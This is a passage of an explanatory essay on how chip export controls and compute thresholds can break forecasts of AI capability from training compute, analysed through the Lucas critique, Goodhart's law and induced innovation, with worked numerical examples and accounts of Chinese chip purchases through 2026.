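# Three ways regulation can break forecasts of AI capability from compute: the Lucas critique, Goodhart's law and induced innovation

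## Forecasting AI capability from compute, and the rules that now restrict or count it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Forecasters use it to predict what future models will be able to do, because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips that supply this compute, and since 2023 several governments have written rules that place obligations on developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount.

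A common objection to compute-based forecasts is that regulation of this sort breaks the link between compute and capability. The objection conflates three mechanisms, each of which would require a different correction to a forecast. Laboratories may change their plans because they expect policy to change, which is the concern of the Lucas critique in economics. They may arrange their work so that the number a regulator records no longer matches what they did, which is a case of Goodhart's law. Or a shortage of chips may lead researchers to get more out of each chip, which economists call induced innovation.

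### What training compute is

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer adjusts repeatedly as it works through training data. Each adjustment takes additions and multiplications, mostly on numbers in floating-point format, so training compute is usually measured as a total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. People often confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken the total to the distance a car has travelled.

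*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit format, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for the European Union's heaviest duties on general-purpose models, would take about 53,000 chip-weeks, such as 5,300 A100s running for ten weeks. This assumes that every chip runs at its rated speed throughout, which none does in practice.

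### Why forecasts rest on it

Forecasts of AI capability from compute rest on empirical regularities called scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss, or error in predicting text, falls as training compute rises. The link between loss and capability is looser. Heim and Koessler claim only that capability tends to improve as loss falls, and Pistillo and colleagues allow for "occasional surprising leaps" in performance as compute increases.

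Compute is also convenient for forecasting because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and an outsider can often work it out roughly from the chips and the training time. It has also grown steadily, by about fourfold a year since 2010 according to Heim and Koessler. At that rate, the compute used in a typical run grows tenfold in about twenty months, and the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster extends the line to estimate how much compute a large run will use in a future year, then converts that amount into a capability score using the pattern fitted to past models. This pattern is called the compute-capability relationship, and the forecast depends on it staying stable.

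### An equation for what the forecast leaves out

A simple equation shows what the conversion depends on:

y = a + b·log10(E·K) + c·log10(X)

Here y is a capability score, such as a scale built from many benchmark tests, and K is training compute. E is algorithmic efficiency, the capability a unit of compute yields relative to a base year in which E equals 1. If a new method gets the same result from half the operations, E doubles. The product E·K is effective compute, the amount the developer would have needed to get the same result with base-year methods. X is the laboratory's other inputs, such as researchers, data and engineering time. The constant a sets the starting level. A tenfold rise in effective compute adds b points to y, and a tenfold rise in X adds c.

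The logarithm builds in diminishing returns. Going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP buys the same b points as going from 10^24 to 10^25, at ten times the number of operations. (A percentage score cannot follow such a line for long, since it stops at 100, so y has to be a scale with no ceiling.)

Forecasters can seldom fit this equation in full. Laboratories rarely publish the data an outsider would need to calculate E or X, and for many models even K is an estimate. Forecasters usually fit y against counted compute alone, meaning the part of a model's compute that a rule, a disclosure or an estimate records. The slope of that line then includes the effects of everything else that has changed along with compute.

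Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Let b be 10 and c be 5, and let K grow fourfold a year, E threefold and X twofold. In logarithms those are yearly steps of 0.60, 0.48 and 0.30. The score rises each year by 10 × (0.60 + 0.48) + 5 × 0.30, or 12.3 points. Compute has risen by 0.60 of a tenfold step in the same year, so the regression credits each tenfold rise in compute with 12.3 / 0.60, about 20 points. The true figure is 10. With steady yearly growth in logarithms of gK, gE and gX, and an accurate count, the general result is

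fitted slope = b·(1 + gE/gK) + c·gX/gK

As long as K, E and X keep growing in the old proportions, the forecast stays accurate despite the error. It becomes inaccurate when something restricts K but not E or X. If K is frozen in the example, the fitted line predicts no progress, while the full equation still predicts 6.3 points a year from E and X. If one laboratory's compute is cut to a tenth, the fitted line predicts a loss of 20 points, while the full equation predicts a loss of 10.

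More data of the same kind would not fix this. When K, E and X all grow steadily, their logarithms rise in lockstep, and no regression can separate their effects. The forecaster needs cases that break the pattern, such as models from the same year with very different amounts of compute, or models from different years with equal compute. Regulation can produce such cases, which is one reason the chip controls are interesting as evidence.

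A forecast also depends on which stages of training the compute count includes. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. With b at 10, that is a gain of 7 to 13 points that a count of the main run leaves out. They still recommend counting only the main run, because the scaling laws describe that run and because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. They were writing before developers put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning after the main run, so the 1% figure should not be applied to current models.

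### Where each mechanism enters

The equation takes K and X as given, but laboratories choose both by following a decision rule, economists' term for how an actor's choices depend on prices, constraints and the policy it expects. A laboratory that expects to lose access to foreign chips next year may buy two years' supply now, or hire researchers in place of servers it doubts it will receive. The Lucas critique applies here because either choice changes how X moves with K. The fitted slope then changes even if b and c stay the same and the laboratory reports every figure honestly.

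Gaming, by contrast, opens a gap between counted compute and K. If a developer places part of a training run outside the legal definition, the count falls but K and the model's capability stay the same. A forecaster who takes the count at face value will wrongly conclude that capable models now take less compute to train.

Scarcity speeds up the growth of E. When chips are hard to get, a method that halves the operations needed is worth more to a laboratory, so more researchers look for one. But E would grow without regulation too, because compute always costs money. Only the growth beyond what would have happened without the rule counts as induced, and nobody observes that baseline directly.

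The same observation can fit all three explanations. Suppose a laboratory reports a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and the model scores as well as older models that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The laboratory may have used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and counted only a third of it, its methods may be three times as efficient, or it may have spent heavily on data and staff because it expected compute to run short.

### Rules that make chips scarce

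Regulation bears on these terms in two quite different ways. Chip export controls are licensing rules, chiefly American, that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. They make an input scarce or dear, and every operation that a laboratory behind the barrier performs becomes more costly to it. The main steps so far:

- **October 2022.** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the arm of the US Commerce Department that licenses such exports, brought in controls on advanced AI chips for China.
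- **October 2023.** BIS widened the controls to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the first limits.
- **January 2025.** In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered licensing system for the whole world that also covered the trained parameters of some AI models.
- **May 2025.** Under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. Many accounts call this the rescission, but as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) makes clear, the formal repeal of most of it came only in November 2026.
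- **January 2026.** BIS began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, where it had previously presumed refusal.
- **June 2026.** The Commerce Department reached past chips to the models themselves. According to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, it required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models.
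- **November 2026.** BIS issued a rule on remote access to chips, in force from 19 November.

The last of these matters a good deal when estimating K for a Chinese laboratory. Earlier controls applied to the physical chip, so a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent time on one in a data centre abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules. BIS (2026) now describes such arrangements as a way to circumvent the controls.

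How much compute went by this route is uncertain. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Omitting a quarter of the compute is a small error on a logarithmic scale, 0.12 of a tenfold step, or little more than a point if b is 10. But the quarter is a national average, and an estimate based on chips inside China could miss nearly the whole training run of a laboratory that trains mainly abroad.

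The new rule requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that chips will serve a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates the limit to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. At the H100's rated speed of roughly 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, 750 chips running continuously would need about five months to reach 10^25 FLOP, so a laboratory confined to one such cluster could not train a model near the frontier.

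The rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting conditions. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already serve the restricted companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

The US government tightened the controls in 2022, 2023 and January 2025, loosened them in May 2025 and January 2026, and tightened them again in November. A laboratory planning a two-year build-out during that time had to predict the next rule while obeying the current one.

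### Rules that attach duties to a count

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. It doesn't restrict the supply of chips, and a developer willing to accept the duties may train as large a model as it can afford. The duties take effect all at once when a run crosses the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP therefore gives a laboratory planning a run of 10^24 FLOP no new reason to save compute, while a laboratory planning 10^27 would have to shrink its run tenfold to avoid the duties. The temptation to use less compute is mostly limited to developers whose planned runs fall just above the threshold.

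- **October 2023.** President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the government on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Pistillo and colleagues call it the first living example of a compute threshold. It had a second trigger as well, for computing clusters above a certain speed, whether or not anyone used them for training. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.
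- **June 2024.** The EU adopted its AI Act, with a line at 10^25 FLOP.
- **September 2024.** California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models above 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million.
- **September 2025.** Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which places transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers of models above 10^26 operations. It took effect in January 2026.
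- **December 2025.** New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which uses the same 10^26 figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, according to Heim and Koessler. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them, including with fines, dates from 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

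The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and governments have pressed it to do so. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own firms. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. By April, the Commission still had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

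The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026. The guidelines on which models and developers the rules cover date from July 2025, and the Commission does not appear to have revised them since. The Digital Omnibus, the large EU amendment of 2026, mainly concerned other parts of the Act. Mondaq (2026) describes later deadlines for "high-risk" uses of AI, a separate category that includes uses in employment and border control.

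If training compute grows fourfold a year, a threshold that only the largest runs crossed in 2023 will be 64 times below the largest runs three years later. A frontier developer therefore has little to gain from staying below the European threshold of 10^25, though it might behave differently near 10^26. Any distortion from the European threshold should appear among smaller developers, and it would barely affect a forecast based only on the most capable models.

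### Two passages that merge the mechanisms

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, argued against compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He contrasts them with the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks more heavily as they grow. Banks want to grow, whereas no AI developer wants to spend more on compute, so a threshold is "yet another incentive to find ways to use less compute", on top of the ordinary wish to save money. He also says that startups, academics and Chinese companies under export controls have an obvious reason to use compute efficiently.

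Ball is right about the direction of both pressures, but he treats them as one, and they differ in size and in whom they affect. Any laboratory short of chips benefits from every saving in compute, whereas a threshold rewards a saving only if it brings the developer below the threshold. A developer near the threshold can also change what gets counted, which is easier than inventing a better algorithm.

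His examples are just as mixed. He cites a model from the company Cohere that beat the original GPT-4 with about one-eighteenth of the parameters. But compute depends on the amount of training data as well as on model size, so a small model trained on far more data can use as much compute as a large one. He cites the Japanese company Sakana AI, which merged existing models into a better one with very little new computation. Whether that is a gain in efficiency depends on whether the count includes the compute used to train the parent models. He also cites a DeepMind method for training across several sites, which lets people pool compute they already have but need not reduce the amount used, and falling chip prices, which raise K for everyone. Only some of this is growth in E, and none of it is evidence that regulation caused the growth.

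The other passage comes from an online discussion of legal limits on FLOP. One participant pointed out that algorithmic progress would weaken any fixed limit over time. Another replied that a limit would speed up that progress, because researchers would prioritize using fewer operations. The second participant called this effect Goodhart's law, because FLOP stops being a good measure of danger once it becomes the target.

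The process that the commenter describes is mostly induced innovation. A binding cap makes compute scarce, and researchers respond by raising E, while the reported FLOP can remain accurate. Goodhart's law also fits loosely, because using the measure for control makes it track danger less well. Heim and Koessler separate efficiency gains from circumvention more carefully, classing the gains as a gradual progression of techniques, but they do not take up the commenter's better point that the rule might itself speed up that progression. The distinction matters because it affects the remedy. Better audits would help if developers were hiding operations, but if they had learned to do more with fewer, an auditor with complete logs would find nothing wrong and the regulator would have to lower the limit.

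## The Lucas critique: decisions that depend on expected policy

The American economist Robert Lucas made the Lucas critique in 1976, when he was writing about inflation and unemployment. Governments at the time used econometric models, large sets of equations fitted to past data, to compare policies they had not yet tried. In the major models, a country could keep unemployment low permanently by tolerating higher inflation. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such simulations gave no useful information about what a new policy would do, however well the equations fitted the past.

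Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, gives a simpler example from American football. A team has four attempts, called downs, to move the ball ten yards, and on the fourth it often kicks the ball away. A forecaster who has watched the Houston Oilers do this nearly every time all season can safely predict that they will do it next week, without understanding the game. If the league then allows six downs, the season's record is still accurate, but Houston has two more tries after the fourth, so no fan would expect the team to kick on fourth down.

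### Why a new policy changes the equations

In Lucas's account, the equations in an econometric model describe people's behaviour, such as how much households spend and how much firms invest. The numbers in the equations, which he groups together as θ, summarize the decision rules people follow.

A decision rule for anything long-lived depends on a forecast. A firm buying a machine it will use for years needs some view of future taxes and prices. A household with a pay rise has to judge whether the rise will last. When a government changes how it sets policy and people understand the change, their forecasts change, and so do their decision rules. θ then takes new values, and a model that keeps the old ones will mispredict the effects of the new policy.

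Lucas compares the true θ before the policy with the true θ after it, so his argument does not depend on measurement error. More data from the earlier period would only make the estimate of the old θ more precise.

One of his examples is household spending. Suppose incomes have fluctuated for years, and households have learned that most changes are temporary. They respond cautiously, so an equation fitted to those years predicts that spending will rise slowly after income does. If the government announces a permanent supplement to everyone's income, households that believe the announcement will raise their spending in full at once. The equation's forecasts will be too low at first but will eventually catch up with actual spending. Lucas shows that if the supplement grows every year, they may never catch up.

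### A tax credit that firms expect to end

His investment example is closer to the case of chips because it concerns equipment. An investment tax credit refunds part of the price of a new machine. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how such credits affect investment, assuming that every credit was permanent. But governments often used the credit to fight recessions, which requires it to be temporary so that firms buy machines sooner.

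Lucas assumes an interest rate of 14% and machines that lose 15% of their value each year. This example adds an invented price of $100 and an invented credit of 10%, and ignores the tax on profits. A year's use of the machine costs a firm the purchase price plus interest, minus the machine's resale value a year later. The resale value depends on next year's credit, because nobody will pay more for a used machine than the price of a new one after the credit, minus an allowance for wear.

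| Credit this year | Credit expected next year | Price paid, with interest | Resale value | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $114.00 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
| 10% | 10% | $102.60 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
| 10% | None | $102.60 | $85.00 | $17.60 |
| None | 10% | $114.00 | $76.50 | $37.50 |

A credit that firms believe to be permanent lowers the cost of a year's use of a machine from $29.00 to $26.10, a saving of $2.90. If the credit instead comes and goes every other year and firms know it, they hold off in years without it, because a machine bought then will have to compete the next year with subsidized ones. In years with the credit, they rush to buy. The cost is $37.50 in a year without the credit and $17.60 in a year with it. That difference of $19.90 is about seven times the effect of the permanent credit, although the machine, the interest rate and the refund are the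 same in both cases.

A ratio of seven is the extreme case, and Lucas gets about 4.5 for a credit that lasts one year and returns after five years on average. He also assumes that firms adjust their equipment fully within a year, and he expects that slower adjustment would lower the ratio somewhat. An estimate based on permanent credits would still be several times too small.

Because the American investment tax credit of 1962 was new, Lucas thinks it would be hard or impossible to work out what rule firms thought the government was following. He also sees no reason to hope for accurate forecasts of how firms will respond to future one-off tax changes. Their responses become predictable when policy follows a stable rule that they understand. When changes follow no announced pattern, he expects firms to learn about them slowly and the model's parameters to drift unpredictably.

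### Next year's forecast and the effect of a policy

Lucas thought the forecasters' short-term record was good and likely to improve. He noticed that they didn't treat θ as fixed. They ignored data from before 1947, refitted their equations often, and shifted the intercept whenever recent predictions had all missed in the same direction. These habits make sense if θ drifts, and they can keep forecasts accurate for a few quarters without explaining the drift. He called his own conclusion "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting.

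The exceptions are policies that change behaviour immediately. Lucas's example is an income tax surcharge that the government says is temporary. Households pay it from savings and keep spending much as before, so a forecast of consumption is wrong in the first quarter.

A forecaster who refits the compute-capability relationship every year is in much the same position as those econometricians. The fitted line may predict next year's best models well, as long as laboratories keep planning as they have. It is a poor guide to how Chinese laboratories would score if the United States lifted the chip controls, or if it kept them until 2035. The two forecasts look alike on paper because both involve putting a value of K into the same equation.

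### A narrow and a broad reading

Economists use the term "Lucas critique" loosely. *Lucas Critique* (Ljungqvist, 2018), an entry in a standard dictionary of economics, describes regression coefficients that "will change along with agents' decision rules in response to a new policy". On a broad reading, the critique covers any number that changes when policy does. Induced innovation would then count too, since export controls that push engineers to find cheaper training methods also change the fitted slope. A forecaster who hears that the critique applies in this broad sense learns only that something may change.

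On the narrow reading, the change has to happen through people's expectations. Lucas's text supports this reading better. His examples of consumption, investment and the supply of goods all depend on forecasts by households or firms. In a footnote, he also treats technological change as a separate source of drift, which a random walk probably describes well.

The narrow reading is more useful here because it treats b and c as policy-invariant parameters and attributes the change to how laboratories choose K and X. A laboratory that starts work on efficient training in 2024 because it expects chips to be scarce in 2026 would be a borderline case. An expectation prompted the research, but the score rises because E rises, so the gain counts as induced innovation. If the same expectation led the laboratory to buy more data and hire more engineers to apply existing methods, X would rise and the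 narrow critique would apply.

### A fitted slope of 15

Suppose that in the equation b is 10, c is 5 and E is constant. Suppose also that X has always risen in proportion to K, so a laboratory with ten times the compute has also had ten times the researchers and data. Each tenfold rise in compute has then added 10 points through compute and 5 through the other inputs, so a line fitted to compute alone has a slope of 15.

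The equation does not require X to rise with K. Doubling X adds 1.5 points whether a laboratory has a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. Suppose X and K rose together because the same investors paid for both.

An export control now cuts one laboratory's K to a tenth. The fitted line predicts a fall of 15 points, which assumes that the laboratory will also lose nine-tenths of its staff and data. But the control leaves the laboratory's budget unchanged. If the laboratory expects the control to last, it has good reason to keep its researchers and data, since those are the inputs it can still buy. With X unchanged, the score falls by 10 points. If the laboratory uses its unspent chip budget to double X, the score falls by 8.5.

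The slope of 15 accurately described the old pattern. It fails because the laboratory no longer ties X to K. Knowing b and c separately would help, but the forecaster would still have to guess X.

A fall of 10 points instead of the 15 the line predicted would not prove that expectations were responsible. A laboratory would also keep its staff if it thought the control would end in six months, since rehiring them would be slow and expensive, or if the control had surprised it and it had not yet rewritten its budget. The laboratory's purchases are better evidence of what it expects.

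### Short restrictions and expected tightening

A small model in Grossman (1984), in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, shows how duration enters. He tells it about students deciding when to study engineering. More of them enrol when next year's expected cost is high, and fewer when this year's cost is high, with this year's cost counting for more:

enrolment = a0 + a1·(expected cost next year) − a2·(cost this year), where a2 is greater than a1

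If a share ρ of a cost increase carries over into the next year, each unit of increase lowers enrolment by a2 − ρ·a1. The same reasoning applies to chip purchases if the control raises chip prices. Using invented values of a2 = 3 and a1 = 2, a one-unit price rise cuts purchases by 3 units if buyers expect it to vanish next year. If they expect half of the rise to persist, purchases fall by 2 units, and if they expect all of it to persist, by 1. Purchases fall more when the rise is temporary because buyers can wait for the price to drop.

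A laboratory that expects a short restriction will therefore postpone its purchases, save the money, and buy heavily once the rule lapses. A forecaster who mistakes that year's sharp drop in purchases for a new trend will be too pessimistic. If the laboratory expects the restriction to last, it pays smugglers' markups or rents chips abroad, and spends the rest of its money on X.

If the laboratory expects regulation to tighten, next year's expected cost rises while this year's does not change, so it buys more before any rule exists. Suppose it doubles K this year and pays for it by halving X. The fitted line, at 15 points per tenfold step, predicts a gain of 4.5 points. The full equation adds 3 points for compute and subtracts 1.5 for the other inputs, for a gain of 1.5. This calculation assumes that the laboratory uses the new chips immediately. If it stores some of them, sales figures overstate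 K before the rule and understate it afterwards, when the laboratory is training on its stock.

### Buying ahead of controls

Chinese companies have bought ahead of export controls several times. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new American rules. Two months later the United States restricted the A800, the chip that made up much of the order. Bloomberg found a similar rush for chipmaking equipment in Chinese customs data. In December 2023, just before Dutch licensing rules cut off exports of some advanced lithography machines, China's imports of such machines from the Netherlands reached about $1.1 billion, roughly ten times the figure of a year earlier. A jump in the last month before a known deadline is what we would expect if buyers were anticipating the rules,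 although deliveries of such expensive machines are uneven even in normal times.

The H20 orders of early 2025 are harder to interpret. The H20 was a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China under the earlier limits. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of the year, according to the technology news site The Information. In April, Washington required a licence for the chip. But the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a very popular model in January, and companies across China wanted chips to run it. Some of the orders were probably a hedge against a ban and some were ordinary demand, but the total doesn't show how much each contributed.

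In October 2026 the same companies, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The card is a workstation product that Nvidia is still allowed to sell in China, and it costs about $11,400. Chinese buyers had earlier shown little interest in such cut-down products, which they thought overpriced for their performance. NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion* links the change partly to fading hopes that Washington would soon allow better chips and partly to a shortage of computing capacity.

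The fading hopes show expectations affecting decisions as Lucas described, since buyers stop waiting once they no longer think something better is coming. But the $35 billion is a bad measure of how strong the effect was. Nvidia had told its partners that they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they asked for, and a customer who expects to get a tenth of an order has good reason to inflate it. The companies also wanted the cards mainly for inference (running finished models), so few of the cards would add to K.

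The order of events is clearest in November 2026. On 12 November, The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to secure capacity because they feared limits on their remote use of advanced processors. BIS issued its rule on remote access four days later. The companies bought capacity before the rule was issued, and said they did so because they expected it.

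Supply had begun to tighten even earlier. On 7 November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia had told data-centre customers to reduce their Chinese business and required that 51% of their revenue come from outside China. A forecaster who dated the restriction from the day the rule took effect would have missed both the rush by Chinese renters and Nvidia's limits on the companies that served them.

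### Chips that Washington allowed and Beijing held back

In 2025 and 2026 there were also cases where American policy loosened and purchases still did not follow. The first involved Nvidia's H20 chip, which Washington cleared for sale again in July 2025. Within weeks, Beijing had cited security risks and advised Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba to suspend their orders, and Nvidia had told its suppliers to stop work (Mukherjee, 2025, *Nvidia halts H20 chip production after China cites security concerns*). The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* puts the number of chips left idle at 700,000.

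Some of that may have been waiting for a better chip. Nvidia and its Chinese customers were hoping for permission to trade in one, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's Roller Coaster for China AI Chips Takes a New Turn*. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the think tank RAND, guessed that Beijing's security worries would vanish if Washington offered a chip based on Nvidia's newer Blackwell design. On his account, Beijing was turning down a poor offer because it expected a better one. But the Chinese government had told customers to stop buying, so they had a reason to stop whether or not they expected a better chip.

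In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese companies. Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) describes the H200 as roughly six times as powerful as the H20, though the H200 is not a Blackwell chip. Nvidia aimed to start shipping before the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February and expected initial orders to total 40,000 to 80,000 chips, but Beijing had not yet approved any purchases. Chinese regulators were considering limiting each company's imports based on how many domestic chips it bought, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

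The American rule of January 2026 allowed the sales under certain conditions, including a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use (Financial Express, 2026). The US government then approved ten Chinese buyers. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not allow large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

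Ten thousand H200s are enough for a serious training run. At a rated speed of about 10^15 operations per second each, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in roughly four months. But the stock in Hong Kong was sixty times as large as one company's share. Any estimate of Chinese compute raised in January because of the American rule would have been far too high by the autumn.

Prices suggest that the shortfall in imports was due to a second government's policy, so it is little evidence of the laboratories' own decision rules. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times the price of a year earlier. If laboratories had lost interest in American chips because they expected Washington to change its policy again, the price should have been weak. The high price is much easier to explain if they wanted the chips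 and could not get them into the country.

Expectations may have influenced Beijing instead. CNA attributes the delay to reluctance to rely more on American technology, and Beijing had grounds for that after the H20 went from legal to banned to legal in four months. But David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, thought Beijing wanted to "prop up and subsidize Huawei", the main Chinese maker of AI chips (Eastland, 2025, *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance*). Protecting an infant industry would make sense even if Washington promised never to change the rules again. Either motive would leave chips in Hong Kong, and Beijing has not said how much each matters.

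Nvidia then stopped shipping. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter to 25 October and had no current plans to ship more. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused delivery before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The Indian Express points to pressure from American lawmakers of both parties, and BIS had issued its remote-access rule the day before. Nvidia may have been responding to blocked demand or anticipating a ban. Only the second would be a case of the Lucas critique, and Nvidia's public statements don't establish which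 it was.

### Sims's objection

Some economists accepted Lucas's point but thought he had exaggerated its importance. The best-known statement of this objection is Sims (1982), *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*. Sims observes that governments rarely choose a new rule once and for all. Policy comes out of bargaining among officials and institutions that change over time, so it always looks partly random to the public. People also learn to discount announced policies, because governments have often failed to carry them out. In his view, most policy changes are moves within a fixed or slowly changing pattern that people already know.

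If Sims is right, past data already contain people's reactions to an unpredictable government. He compares the problem to a tax on peanuts. The tax's effect on the price depends on both supply and demand, but an economist who has seen the tax go up and down can estimate that effect without separating the two. Similarly, a model can capture how people respond to policy without explicitly modeling how they form expectations. He concludes that the critique is "a cautionary footnote" to policy analysis and does not undermine its foundations.

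Grossman describes a related argument by Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon. The method that Lucas and Sargent built on the critique compares permanent policies, as though each change were the last. But people who have lived through one change of policy will expect others, so the method contradicts the critique. Sargent conceded this, but defended the method on the ground that if a model also explains the government's choices, an economic adviser has nothing left to advise on. That defence is of little use to someone who only wants to forecast what laboratories will do.

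The objection is strong for chip rules in recent years. A Chinese laboratory that has seen the rules tighten, loosen and tighten again will not assume that another change will last. Its wariness already affects the data from 2023 to 2026, so a slope fitted to those years reflects it.

This argument is much weaker for the first controls, because Sims's peanut economist needs to have seen the tax vary. Laboratories in the 2010s could buy any chips they could pay for, so even careful analysis of the scores and training runs from that decade would not show how a laboratory behaves when it can't. Sims accepts that the critique is correct in principle as a warning.

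Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, treat the dispute as a question of degree. In their model, the central bank switches at random between a regime of low money growth and one of high money growth. The public can't see which regime is in force and has to infer it from the bank's actions. Each policy move has a direct effect, which an ordinary fitted model captures, and may have a further effect if people revise their beliefs about the regime. Leeper and Zha call a move modest if its direct effects stay within the usual range, which they set at about two standard deviations. Modest moves give people little reason to revise their beliefs, so the fitted model still predicts the effects well. They find that many of the moves the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest.

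They also find that a small lasting change is more likely to break a fitted model than a large brief one, because persistence convinces people that the regime has changed. If the same holds for chips, the January 2026 loosening could have been large and still changed few plans if buyers thought it would soon be reversed. A series of small tightenings could do more to make a laboratory reorganize around scarce compute.

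But their test needs a long record. In the version they simulate, the regimes last 30 and 10 years on average, and they fit their empirical model to decades of American data. Chip controls are four years old and have had only a handful of major changes, too few to estimate the size of an ordinary one.

The remote-access rule shows how far expectations can differ among companies in the same trade. Chinese renters were rushing to secure capacity days before the rule appeared. Some of the data centres that served them had bought advanced Nvidia chips for Chinese customers, and after the announcement sellers began offering thousands of B300s, according to Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*. The hourly rent for a B300 fell about 7%, from $7.72 in late October to $7.19. The data centres may not have expected the rule, or they may have thought the risk worth taking at the prices Chinese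 customers were paying.

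## Goodhart's law: measures that fail once they are used for control

In the cases above, a forecaster with a perfect count of every laboratory's compute could still have made a wrong forecast, because laboratories and chip buyers had changed their plans. People usually cite Goodhart's law for a different failure, in which the count itself stops tracking what it was used to measure. But the law began as a remark about British banking, and the episode behind it looks much like one of Lucas's examples.

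### British money in the early 1970s

The British economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, when monetarists such as Milton Friedman were arguing that the quantity of money drives spending and prices. A central bank can use that idea only if the amount of money people want to hold depends predictably on incomes and interest rates, and the Bank asked Goodhart to find out whether it did in Britain. As Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997), the 1970 results showed a fairly stable relationship for M1, a narrow measure of money, and £M3, a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits.

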